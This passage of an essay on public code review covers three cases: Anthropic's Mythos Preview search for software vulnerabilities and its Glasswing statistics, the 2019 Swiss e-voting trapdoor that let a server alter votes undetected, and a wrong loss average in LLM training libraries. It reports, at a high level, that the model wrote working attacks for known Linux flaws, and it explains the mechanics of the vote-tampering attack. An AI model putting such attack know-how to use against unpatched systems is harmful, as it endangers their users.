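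Some old bugs are much simpler. Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old vulnerability in FreeBSD, another public operating system, that let a stranger take over certain file servers. The program had 96 bytes for some incoming data but accepted up to 400. This mistake is about as plain as the missing length check in Heartbleed, and a reader who studied those lines could have caught it. Carlini and colleagues suspect that people skip such code because they think "obviously someone would have checked that before". If they are right, publication can contribute to the neglect, because each reader assumes that others have looked.

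### How Anthropic searched

Anthropic put a copy of each program and its source code in an environment without internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to test the guess. Each run ended with either a statement that there was no bug or a report and an input that triggered the bug. To keep the runs from finding the same bug hundreds of times, Anthropic started each one on a different file. The model had first ranked the files from 1 to 5, so files that read data from the internet came early and files that only define constants came last. Finally, another copy of the model filtered out real but trivial bugs.

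Anthropic ran this process about a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total, and it produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old bug. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would find it. The whole search, at up to $20,000, was cheap for a company but cost up to ten times what OpenSSL usually received in donations in a year before Heartbleed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000.

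The bugs in OpenBSD and FFmpeg are easy to confirm. If a report includes an input that crashes the program, anyone can try it, and the tool AddressSanitizer stops a program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that an earlier model had found, and all of them were real. Carlini and colleagues admit that they lose this near-perfect check for logic errors, where a person has to decide what the program was supposed to do.

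They also compared their models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google-backed service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. With one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two least severe kinds and took complete control of ten fully patched programs. A model that reads code therefore seems to find many bugs that fuzzers miss.

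However, Anthropic presented only selected evidence in April. It reported that hired experts had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases. Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, that this left out how often the model raised false alarms before anyone filtered its output. They also expected the model to do worse on software unlike its training data, such as the programs in medical devices, and noted that the security company AISLE had reproduced many of the published finds with smaller, public models. This last point may be weaker than it sounds, because a bug is much easier to find once someone has announced where it is.

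### How many of the findings are real?

On the day it announced the OpenBSD bug, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave roughly 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview, but did not release the model to the public. These organizations searched their own systems, and Anthropic searched open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard for the open-source search, which showed these totals on 2 November. The percentages are shares of the first row.

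| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model produced, so 37,966 is not a count of vulnerabilities Anthropic found. The rows are also not strictly successive stages, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to the maintainers without the outside check. Anthropic had not yet reported many confirmed bugs because it lacked the capacity.

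The firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590, especially since Anthropic sends the firms the most serious-looking findings first. The confirmed findings also include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

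The most critical account of these results is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has some interest in the comparison. It counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings in coded form until Anthropic can reveal them. The ledger had 7,349 entries, or 19.4 percent of the candidates. Only 217 were marked "fixed", which is 3.0 percent of the ledger and 0.57 percent of the candidates.

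VulnCheck copied its totals correctly, but the dashboard gives 629 patches, nearly three times as many as 217, probably because the ledger shows little about a finding until its period of secrecy ends. VulnCheck's own records also suggest that there were more than 217 patches. They contain 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic, and maintainers have usually repaired a flaw by the time it enters the catalogue. Even by the higher figure, maintainers had patched only 12.4 percent of what Anthropic reported to them.

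VulnCheck also misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates (1,670 in its own table) as a sign that other people had found the same bugs while Anthropic's reports were waiting. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's *own* findings. A bug that outsiders already knew about would appear among the 419 withdrawn entries. So the jump in duplicates since September mostly shows that Anthropic had been counting some bugs twice.

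The press account of the dispute introduced new errors. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, excludes duplicates and withdrawn entries, leaving 5,276 findings, and says that "almost 13%" of these, or 4,866, had gone to maintainers. In fact, 4,866 is 92 percent of those findings and about 13 percent of all candidates. The article also says the 217 fixes are under half a percent of all candidates, when they are slightly over. Anthropic hadn't answered the magazine's request for comment by publication, but a month earlier it had said that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

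Anthropic responded to the bottleneck in October by launching OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports to maintainers who sign up. No human reviews the reports first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that security testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 good enough to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid. An OpenSSL engineer said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

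The results were more mixed for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers received 45 vulnerability reports on 5 November. Four days later, VulnCheck reported that the maintainers had rejected 19 of the 34 reports made public so far, or 56 percent. But nine of the 34 were still undecided, so the rejection rate among the 25 decided reports was 76 percent.

A report that wrongly claims a vulnerability can still identify a bug. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives a first verdict on all 45 reports. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested repair would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Although 40 of the 45 reports (89 percent) were wrong to claim a vulnerability, 41 (91 percent) had found something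 that needed correcting.

The testers who looked at the 97 findings saw only those rated high or critical, while the scanner had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low. That may explain much of the difference. Stenberg also says that curl recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so a few of the 36 might have qualified a year earlier.

Earlier scans of curl show that when one tool finds nothing, a later scan may still find vulnerabilities. In May, Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of curl, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026), and the maintainers accepted one. In August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's scanner showed an empty list. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says that AISLE's system found six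 vulnerabilities within days. AISLE has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells the system, but Anthropic's scanner then found five more vulnerabilities in November.

AI tools look for different things than users or fuzzers do. Stenberg wrote in May that they can detect when code doesn't do what its comment says, and can apply the rules of the protocols curl is supposed to follow, but that he had not seen them discover a new kind of flaw. In November he added that they tend to report problems no user has run into. This makes many of the reports less important, but it also addresses a weakness in Raymond's argument, which depended on a user noticing that something had gone wrong.

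### Who repairs them?

Confirming a bug takes a person some time, and fixing it usually takes longer. Someone has to understand the cause, change the code without breaking anything else, test the change, publish a new version and warn users. The AI can help with some of this. Several of curl's 45 reports came with a suggested fix, and a few of these were almost exactly right. More often, a maintainer had to read an overlong report and write the fix himself. Eleven of the bugs were still open about two weeks later.

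The shortage was visible within weeks of the launch. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported in May that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had told them about, and that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. In the same period Mozilla, which publishes the code of Firefox but pays engineers to work on it, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version. Both groups had published their code and had help from the same model, but whether they had staff seems to have mattered much more.

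A post on the blog Open Source Security takes the large number of findings as further evidence that hardly anyone had been reading the code. Its author thinks reporting bugs and coordinating repairs always took far more work than finding the bugs, and expects many unpaid maintainers to quit. That prediction is a guess, but the numbers show reports arriving faster than repairs. VulnCheck counts 11,813 new candidates between early September and early November.

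Anthropic will nevertheless give maintainers less time. It used to keep a serious bug secret for up to 90 days while they repaired it. For reports sent from January 2027, the limit will be 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company argues that other models are increasingly likely to find the same bug, so secrecy protects users for a shorter time. Some independent evidence supports this. VulnCheck noticed in June that maintainers had patched some of the bugs before Anthropic reported them, and AISLE had found and repaired one OpenSSL flaw first. But a maintainer who repairs serious bugs one at a time, taking two weeks for each, can finish only two before the deadline.

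The repair also has to reach users. Publishing it shows attackers where the bug was, and they can attack any machine whose owner has not yet installed it. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities. It chose 40 that looked usable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. One of the two attacks they describe took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

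One way around the shortage is to make fewer bugs matter. In October, TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* described a search of 25 open-source projects for code that strangers could reach but didn't need to. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, anyone could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before the program checked whether its owner had allowed that feature. The OpenSSH developers changed this in version 10.6, which put about 20 percent of the code out of reach of people who haven't logged in. A change like this gives some protection against undiscovered bugs in that code, without anyone having to find and confirm them one by one.

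### The same tools on closed programs

Because OpenBSD's code is public, Anthropic could search it without asking anyone. Openness seems to have helped, although finding the bug took 27 years and an AI model. But Carlini and colleagues report that the model, Mythos Preview, also works on programs whose source code is secret. Customers receive these programs as instructions for the processor, which are very hard for people to read. The model first reconstructs plausible source code from these instructions. Anthropic then gives it both the instructions and the reconstructed code and asks for vulnerabilities as before.

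Anthropic says that this produced ways to crash servers remotely, take control of smartphones and gain full rights on desktop computers. Nobody had repaired these bugs in April, so Anthropic could not give details. It instead published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports, so that it can later prove it had them. Until it releases the reports, outsiders cannot check the results. Anthropic also did not measure how much worse the model does with reconstructed code than with the original.

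The owner of a closed program has the real source code and can run the same search on it. Many Glasswing partners did so. Anthropic wrote in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. By October the partners had reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's own scanning of open-source projects. We can't tell from these totals whether closed programs have more defects, because the partners' figure comes from a survey, covers a different period and includes open as well as closed software. The partners' figure does show that a company can now get much more scrutiny of its code without publishing it.

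A tool that perfectly reconstructs the source code would help attackers as much as if the company had suddenly published it. In the earlier example of Anderson's model, sudden publication cut the attacker's work from 500 hours to 125. Real reconstructions are imperfect, so the drop would be smaller, but companies that have relied on secrecy for years may still lose part of its protection without gaining any outside reviewers.

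Openness keeps a clearer advantage in the later stages. Stenberg posted curl's 45 reports publicly, so anyone can dispute a verdict, offer a fix or check whether the eleven open bugs have been closed. When a closed-source vendor announces that it found and fixed hundreds of flaws, its customers usually can't check which others it decided not to fix.

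## The Swiss voting system: publication exposes what appointed reviewers missed

Swiss Post, the national postal service, published the source code of Switzerland's new internet voting system on 7 February 2019. On 12 March, 33 days later, three outside researchers announced a critical flaw that let the people running an election change votes and still produce a valid-looking proof of an honest count. The flaw was exposed much faster than the OpenBSD bug, which sat in public code for 27 years, and before any canton (a Swiss state) had used the new system in a real vote.

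Swiss cantons had been trying out internet voting since 2004. According to SCRT's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (2022), 15 of them took part in more than 300 trials up to early 2019. Four used an older system, developed by the Barcelona company Scytl, that could serve at most half of the voters. Swiss Post wanted to offer Scytl's new version to all voters. Federal law allowed this only if the system provided proof that nobody had tampered with the votes and Swiss Post published the system's source code.

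### What the system had to prove

A server that receives votes over the internet can link each vote to its sender. To keep the votes secret, the Swiss system passes the encrypted votes through four servers before anyone reads them. Each server shuffles the votes and encrypts them again so that they look different. This prevents anyone from matching a vote to a voter, but it also hides whether a server has replaced a vote. Each server therefore has to prove that the votes it sends out are the ones it received, without revealing the new order. The law required the result to be correct as long as at least one server was honest.

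The proof works by giving each vote a weight. Suppose four people vote, and the numbers 2, 3 and 7 stand for the candidates. Once the server has fixed its new order, it gets an unpredictable number, say 10. The first vote to arrive then has weight 10, the second 100, the third 1,000 and the fourth 10,000, and each vote must keep its weight when it leaves. If the server has changed nothing, each candidate has the same total weight before and after. (The real check works on encrypted votes, so nobody learns the totals.)

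If the server replaces the second vote with a vote for candidate 3, it can still make the totals match by giving false weights.

```
in:    vote       2       2       3        7
       weight    10     100   1,000   10,000

out:   vote       2       3       3        7
       weight   110       0   1,000   10,000
```

Candidate 2 has a total of 110 on both sides, and the false vote has no effect on the check although it counts fully in the election. To prevent this, the server must also prove that its weights are 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 in some order. The false weights would fail that second check. The proof therefore depends on the server using the same weights in both checks.

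### A commitment that opens two ways

A cryptographic commitment is supposed to hold the server to one set of weights. The server fixes a number without showing it, as if in a sealed envelope, and cannot change it later. To commit to a number *a*, the server picks a secret random number *r* and calculates H<sup>r</sup> × G<sup>a</sup>, where H and G are public numbers. It then divides the result by a large prime and publishes the remainder.

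Here is a toy version with the prime 23, H = 2 and G = 8.

```
a = 4, r = 5:   2^5 × 8^4 =     131,072  →  remainder 18
a = 7, r = 7:   2^7 × 8^7 = 268,435,456  →  remainder 18
```

A server that has published 18 can claim to have committed to either 4 or 7. Anyone who knows that 8 = 2<sup>3</sup> can work out the second line. Raising *a* from 4 to 7 adds nine factors of 2, so *r* must fall by nine, from 5 to −4. The remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so an *r* of 7 gives the same remainder as −4.

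The real system used a prime of about 617 digits. At that size, nobody knows a practical way to work out which power of H gives G. But someone who creates G by choosing a power of H already knows that power, and this secret is called a trapdoor. In Scytl's code, each server created its own G and H, each time choosing a random exponent and raising a fixed number to that power. A server that kept the exponents could cheat, and no auditor could check whether it had deleted them. The usual solution is to derive such numbers from a public text by a fixed calculation, which anyone can repeat to confirm that nobody started from an exponent.

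Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* how a server with the trapdoor could treat the same commitment as containing the honest weights in one check and the false weights in the other. They also published examples that anyone with a copy of the system could test. In these, they changed the votes 2, 2, 3, 7 to 2, 3, 3, 7, and the proof still passed.

To carry out the attack, the cheating server had to know the random numbers that voters' computers had used to encrypt the votes it changed, which it might get through malware. A second method, for the last server in the chain, did not need these numbers but worked only if somebody had chosen certain election settings to suit it. Swiss Post stressed in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* that an attacker would need control of its secured infrastructure and help from several insiders. Lewis told Motherboard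 that Swiss Post itself had that control. Her objection seems right, because the proof was meant to ensure that voters would not have to trust the people running the servers.

### What earlier reviewers had done

Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern independently found the same flaw. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who read the report but took no part in the work, told Motherboard that any experienced cryptographer should have known the design was wrong.

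Several experts had already looked at the system, however. Swiss Post described the code it published as certified and said that the auditing firm KPMG had audited the system three times, but it never released the reports. Scytl (2019) declared on 22 February that outside cryptographers had approved the protocols, and dismissed early critics as having mostly misunderstood them. Scytl had also written a formal proof of the system's security, but the proof assumed that the shuffle was sound, so it could be free of mistakes and still fail to reveal the trapdoor.

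Swiss Post admitted, though, that someone had identified the flaw in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Haines, Lewis and colleagues, in *How not to prove your election outcome*, add that, by Scytl's account, the published program already contained code for choosing the numbers safely. The program didn't use that code, and as far as they know no official audit found this. So publication exposed, at least in part, a repair that nobody had properly checked for about two years. We also can't tell how many other flaws the auditors caught, since their reports are secret.

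### The version already in use

Two more critical flaws came out before the end of March. Both concern a shortcut in the system's proofs. Normally a verifier sends the prover an unpredictable question to answer. The shortcut lets the prover calculate the question itself from a hash of everything it claims. Scytl's code left part of the claim out of that calculation, so a cheat could work out the question and answer first and then choose a claim to fit them.

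One consequence was that a server could turn valid votes into nonsense and still produce an apparently valid proof that it had decrypted them correctly. The other affected the older system, which four cantons had been using since 2016. Voters there received a sheet by post with a secret code for each possible answer, and after voting they compared the code on the screen with the one on paper. Malicious software on a voter's computer could exploit the flaw to send a meaningless vote and still get the right code back, so the voter would believe that the vote had counted.

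In *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019), Swiss Post ruled out past manipulation because the count would have revealed the invalid votes. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on someone noticing and investigating those votes. Haines and colleagues point out that the official verification would formally have passed.

The rule on publishing source code covered only systems with the newer kind of proof, so it did not apply to the system in use. Researchers found that system's flaw by reading the published code of its successor. The publication also helped voters in Australia. Haines and colleagues report that flaws they had described were also present in Scytl's software for a state election in New South Wales. The election was under way at the time, and the software's code was not open to public review.

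On 12 March the Swiss Federal Chancellery, which oversees electronic voting, announced that the new system did not meet the legal requirements. In *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw …* (2019), it told Swiss Post to improve its security processes and said it would review its own certification procedure. By 29 March Swiss Post had withdrawn the older system from the vote of 19 May. The Chancellery still allowed six other cantons to use a system from Geneva that did not have the flaw (*Federal Chancellery to review e-voting*, 2019). Geneva gave up its system in June and Swiss Post gave up its own in July, leaving Switzerland without internet voting.

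### Expert readers and a precise requirement

Alongside the publication, Swiss Post invited the public to attack a running copy of the system for four weeks. About 3,200 people from 137 countries took part. At the end of March, Swiss Post compared their results with the reports it had received on the source code.

| | Attacks on the running system | Reports on the source code |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 173 | 84 |
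| Accepted | 16 | 28 |
| Critical | 0 | 3 |

The few experts and the thousands of amateurs had different tasks, so their results don't show which group was better at finding defects. An outsider attacking a server cannot easily test what its operator could do. The test offered up to 50,000 francs for changing votes without detection, but iTnews' *Swiss government invites public to find holes in e-voting system* notes that flaws in the source code did not count as part of it. It is better to compare the experts with other readers of the source code. Scytl said on 22 February that hundreds of people had already signed up to see the code, yet we know of only five who found the trapdoor, and they worked in cryptography or computer security. This fits the many-eyes claim only if "enough eyes" means a few people with the relevant expertise.

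These readers also knew what the code had to guarantee. The law required that nobody be able to change votes undetected if one server was honest. The mathematicians who designed the shuffle proof had published the assumption it needs, which is that nobody knows the trapdoor. A reader could go straight to the lines that create G and H and check whether they ensure this. Lewis and colleagues found the program very hard to follow and examined only a small part of it, but that was enough to show that the system failed.

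Scytl's own specification was much less useful because it described the unsafe way of choosing the numbers. An auditor who only checked that the code matched it would have approved the flaw. The document was also unclear in places. Haines and colleagues found that dishonest software could change a voter's answer to an important question and still obtain the right code for it, if the code for a less important question was wrong. The specification did not say whether the server should then send the voter the one correct code or none, so the researchers and the system's makers did not fully agree that this was a defect.

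Swiss Post and Scytl could no longer call the criticism a misunderstanding once the researchers had used the trapdoor to publish a false count with a proof that passed. The government had to decide within weeks, because the cantons needed federal permission to use the system and most of them planned to offer it by October. By comparison, someone who finds a flaw in an obscure library may wait years for a reply.

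### The conditions for reading the code

The ordinance said that anyone could examine the code and publish studies of it, but Swiss Post added conditions. People with access could not share the code, had to report vulnerabilities confidentially, and had to consult Swiss Post before publishing any findings. Before publishing a vulnerability, they also had to wait 45 days from their last exchange with the owners about it. Even someone who reported a flaw on the day of the release could not have published it before 24 March, the last day of the public test. Every further message would have extended the wait.

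Lewis, Pereira and Teague refused to sign. They worked from a copy that somebody had put online and asked researchers with official access to confirm that it was genuine. Scytl had said it would answer only comments made through the official channel, because it could not vouch for other copies. Haines and colleagues later thanked Swiss Post for receiving their analysis in a civilized way, but called the free circulation of the code "a good thing for Swiss democracy". Without the online copy, the public might still have learned of the flaw from the other two discoverers, but perhaps not as soon.

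The rules are now much closer to what the researchers wanted. Article 12 of the current ordinance, reproduced on droit-bilingue.ch, requires the owner to publish the code online for free, without registration and in good time before the system is used. Anyone may discuss the code and publish flaws they find in it, and the documents must be easy to read and analyze. Another paragraph limits the owner's right to take legal action against people who break its conditions of use.

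### The redesigned system

Swiss Post bought the system from Scytl in 2020 and has published the revised code since 2021. Reviewers soon found more problems. Experts working for the Federal Chancellery noticed that the specification lacked detail on how the system's parts should identify each other. When Swiss Post investigated, it discovered another way to attack the codes that voters check. Researchers updating the formal proofs at Swiss Post's request found an attack that would have revealed everyone's vote. Both groups were appointed, so appointment alone can't explain why earlier reviewers missed defects.

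According to Swiss Post's *Publications and source code*, it has also run a permanent bug bounty since 2021, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Swiss Post offers up to 230,000 euros for a vulnerability, according to the *Information on the Code of Conduct*. It also holds yearly tests in which people try to break into the running system. In 2022, 3,400 participants made almost 70,000 attacks and none got in. Swiss Post's *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test July 2024* (2024) records that a hacker earned 4,500 francs that year, including a bonus of 3,000 for being the first to report a confirmed finding. In 2025, participants sent in 26 reports and Swiss Post paid out 500 euros in total.

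None of those 26 reports concerned the source code or the cryptography, according to Swiss Post's *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test* (2025). This may mean that few serious flaws remain, or that hardly any participants studied those parts. The 2019 test had no critical findings either, although the system had three critical flaws at the time.

The Chancellery therefore still pays specialists to read the code. One of them is Rolf Haenni, who had found the trapdoor as an outsider. *Examination of the Swiss Post Internet Voting System* (Haenni, Koenig and Locher, 2026) covers five releases between June and December 2025. Each release can introduce new mistakes, so a thorough review in 2021 provides little information about the program people vote with today.

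### How much of this applies to AI?

Some of these conditions are achievable for AI. Capable researchers would study a published model, and public interest is high. A government could also require a review before a model's release, with the power to delay it. The timing is harder to match, because people can start using an open-weight model on the day of its release and its developer cannot recall it. Swiss Post could publish its code and keep the system out of elections until the reviewers had finished.

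The biggest difference is that language models lack a specification. Anyone can see that 2, 3, 3, 7 is not an honest count of 2, 2, 3, 7. But if a chatbot tells a man with mild chest pain to see his doctor in the morning, one physician may consider this dangerous and another may find it sensible given what the man wrote. Publishing the weights lets both of them reproduce the answer as often as they like, but it doesn't settle whether the answer is a defect.

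Parts of an AI system do have precise requirements, however. The training code is supposed to perform particular calculations, such as averaging the model's errors over a batch of examples. A reader who knows the formula can check whether the code follows it, much as the cryptographers did with the shuffle.

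## A wrong average in the public code used to train language models

In October 2024, users of several popular libraries for training language models learned that the libraries had been averaging a model's errors incorrectly whenever they split a batch of examples into parts. The code was public and the correct formula fits on one line, yet the bug was still there three years after somebody first noticed it.

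### An average of averages

Training reduces a model's loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the next token. The program usually averages the loss over a batch of texts before it adjusts any weights, because a single text is a poor guide to how they should change. Large batches need a lot of memory, but a graphics card with room for only 4 texts can still handle a batch of 32 if the program splits it into eight parts. For each part, the program works out how every weight should change (the gradient). It adds up the eight results, then adjusts the weights once. This method, called gradient accumulation, should have the same effect as processing all 32 texts together, apart from tiny rounding errors.

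The libraries averaged the loss within each part and then averaged the averages, which is correct only if every part has the same number of tokens. If one part has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0 and the other has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, this method gives 1.5, but the correct mean loss per token is 1.9.

```
correct:    (10 × 1.0 + 90 × 2.0) / 100  =  1.9
libraries:  (1.0 + 2.0) / 2              =  1.5
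```

The short text has a tenth of all the tokens but half the influence on the weights, so each of its tokens counts nine times as much as a token in the long text. A model trained on short greetings and long proofs would learn too much from the greetings.

As with the OpenBSD bug, each half of the code looks fine on its own. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that in Transformers, the company's popular library for language models, each model calculated its own average loss, which was right for a single batch. A separate program, the Trainer, then combined the averages as if they all counted equally.

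According to *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026), the method comes from code for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. It was correct there because developers usually pack that text into pieces of equal length, so an average of averages gives the right answer. It became a bug when people reused it for fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of very different lengths, such as questions and answers.

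### Who noticed

Benjamin Marie, whom Hugging Face credits with reporting the bug, found it by comparing training runs. In early October 2024 he trained small models with 32 texts at a time, and then with one text at a time accumulated over 32 steps. The accumulated runs gave much worse results.

In *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), Daniel and Michael Han, who develop the free fine-tuning library Unsloth, describe how they found the cause. They split a batch of 16 texts in five different ways and found that more steps always gave a higher loss. Researchers had seen the same effect with more precise arithmetic, which counted against the popular explanation of rounding error. When the Hans removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, so the division had to be the cause.

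They also offer a proof that the wrong average is always too high, but in the example above it is too low. The proof assumes that every text has the same *total* loss, so short texts have a higher loss per token. That may often be roughly true, since a model has little context at the start of a text, and it would explain why the Hans only saw the loss rise.

They credit a researcher called Zhaofeng with discovering the problem in 2021. Other people ran into it too, including a user who had spent a day and a half on the question and asked, in the forum thread *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, whether the averaging in Hugging Face's code was wrong. This user had found the right lines but wanted to add up the parts' average losses instead, which would have made the total far too large. Somebody replied that averaging was the natural choice. The user accepted this, and supposed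 that the differences they had seen between training runs came from ordinary features of the model, such as dropout, which deliberately adds randomness to training.

A more persistent user posted in *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a thread on the forum of PyTorch, a library that much AI software builds on. The user's loss was 4.0953 with four parts and 4.0978 with sixteen. The numbers should have matched, because the user had switched off the obvious sources of randomness. Most people would ignore a difference of 0.06 percent, but this user eventually traced it to the average and proposed the same correction that Hugging Face adopted.

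Another person worked out the whole problem by reading the code, using four sentences of 100 to 400 tokens as an example, then asked whether he had misunderstood something. Marie had asked much the same question. People who doubt a popular library seem to doubt themselves first, which is another form of the assumption that somebody must already have checked the code.

### The repair

Hugging Face published its account on 16 October 2024, a day after hearing from Unsloth, and said it had shipped a fix in less than 24 hours. The Trainer would now count the tokens in all the parts beforehand and divide the total loss by that number. Hugging Face was still working on the most popular models, however, and said it would ask volunteers to help with the rest. It also described the fault as mostly a default that users should have replaced, but users who did not know the default was wrong had little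 reason to replace it.

Some problems took longer to fix. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), by a member of the Transformers team, points out that the same error occurs when several graphics cards share a batch, because each card has only its own token count. The cards can exchange their counts, but this takes time. The post recommends the exchange for exact results and says that the results are extremely close without it. In January 2025 Unsloth (2025) listed a correction to its library, which had not been applying the fix to Llama 3.2 Vision.

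After the repair, a user of Transformers 4.46.1 complained in *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?* that the loss was far larger with accumulation than without it. An error of that size is much easier to notice than the original one.

Other libraries needed separate fixes. Limozin and colleagues found the wrong average in verl, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory too. The developers of verl corrected it in November 2025, but the other two libraries still had it when the paper came out in April 2026, eighteen months after the bug became widely known.

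### How much harm did it do?

The Hans wrote that the bug affected everyone's training, including pretraining. That claim is too broad if developers pack their pretraining text into equal pieces. The Hans showed that the bug changes a model's weights. In their test, the difference from a model trained on the full batch grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as they split the batch into more parts, while rounding alone accounted for 0.0068. These figures don't measure whether the model's answers get worse.

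To measure that, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model for mathematics, on about 46,000 problems with worked solutions. They used OpenRLHF with and without the wrong average, and with and without another bug they had found. They trained each version three times and took the average score on six tests.

| Training code | Average score | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
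| Both bugs | 48.3 | ±0.8 |
| Only the average corrected | 49.1 | ±0.9 |
| Only the other bug corrected | 53.4 | ±0.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 | ±0.2 |
| verl, a separately written library | 53.8 | ±0.1 |

Correcting the average added less than a point each time. With three runs per version, we can't be sure that this wasn't luck.

The other bug did much more damage. It was in DeepSpeed, a library that OpenRLHF and others use to save memory. DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the weights, in the computer's main memory, and it must then copy the gradients there. In simplified form, the code did this:

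```
for each part of the batch:
    add its gradient to the running total
    if this is the first part:
        copy the total to the optimizer
```

The program should copy the total after every part, but it did so only after the first, so the optimizer used only the first part. With a batch of 32 texts split into eight parts, the program processed all 32 texts but trained the model on only four. A developer introduced this mistake in September 2024, about 19 months before the paper described it. It is plain enough that someone reading the code could have caught it.

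The error misled other researchers. Several teams said their new ways of training models to reason beat the usual method of fine-tuning on worked solutions and then training by trial and reward. At least two of these teams had weakened the usual method by running it with faulty libraries, while their own methods ran on verl, which does not use DeepSpeed. With correct code, the usual method scored 57.0 on mathematics, against 53.2 for the best new method. Its developers had compared it with a model trained on poorly chosen settings, so bugs don't explain the whole reversal. Earlier papers had also reported that another model, Llama-3.1-8B, couldn't follow a long set of instructions. It could after correct fine-tuning, so the bug had probably caused the failure, rather than a limitation of the model.

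Ai2, the institute behind the Olmo models, noticed that models trained with its own code did worse than models trained in other settings. *Tulu 3* (2024) traces this largely to the wrong average. Ai2 switched to summing the losses instead of averaging them, so that each token counts the same however the program splits the batch.

### Why such bugs are silent

The wrong average is a silent bug, which means that the program neither stops nor reports an error. A model trained with it still learns, because the gradient of each part still points roughly toward a lower loss. The loss falls and the model gives reasonable answers. Nobody knows what score the model would have reached with correct code, so they have nothing to compare its score with.

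Even an expert who notices the average may not be able to call it a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three ways of combining the losses when training a model by reward, including one that counts every text equally and one that counts every token equally, and developers use all three. But the choice affects how the model writes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two training runs that differ only in this line of code, in which one model drifts toward concise answers and the other starts to ramble.

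Counting every text equally can therefore be a sensible decision. But the libraries counted every part equally, which nobody would choose on purpose, because it made a text's influence depend on how many parts the user's computer memory required and which other texts happened to be in the same part.

This also suggests that researchers can find silent bugs without knowing the right answer, by running the same calculation in two ways that should agree. *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?* (2026) shows why they should do this early. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the training program used less precise copies of some weights to save time. These copies had become disconnected from the gradient calculation, and the resulting gradient was 87 percent wrong. The researchers discovered this only after they had scored the study, and had to discard the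 results. They now compare the fast calculation with a fully precise one before each training run.

### Random numbers that repeated

In 2021 another silent bug was found in a lot of public code. Programs that train image models often vary each picture slightly, for example by cropping it at a random position. PyTorch can use several processes to prepare the pictures faster. On many systems, each process starts as a copy of the main program, including the state of the random number generator in NumPy, a common mathematics library. Four processes may then draw the same "random" numbers and crop their first pictures at the same position. A user in the thread *Random seed is reset inside DataLoader?* adds that the same numbers repeat in every pass through the data.

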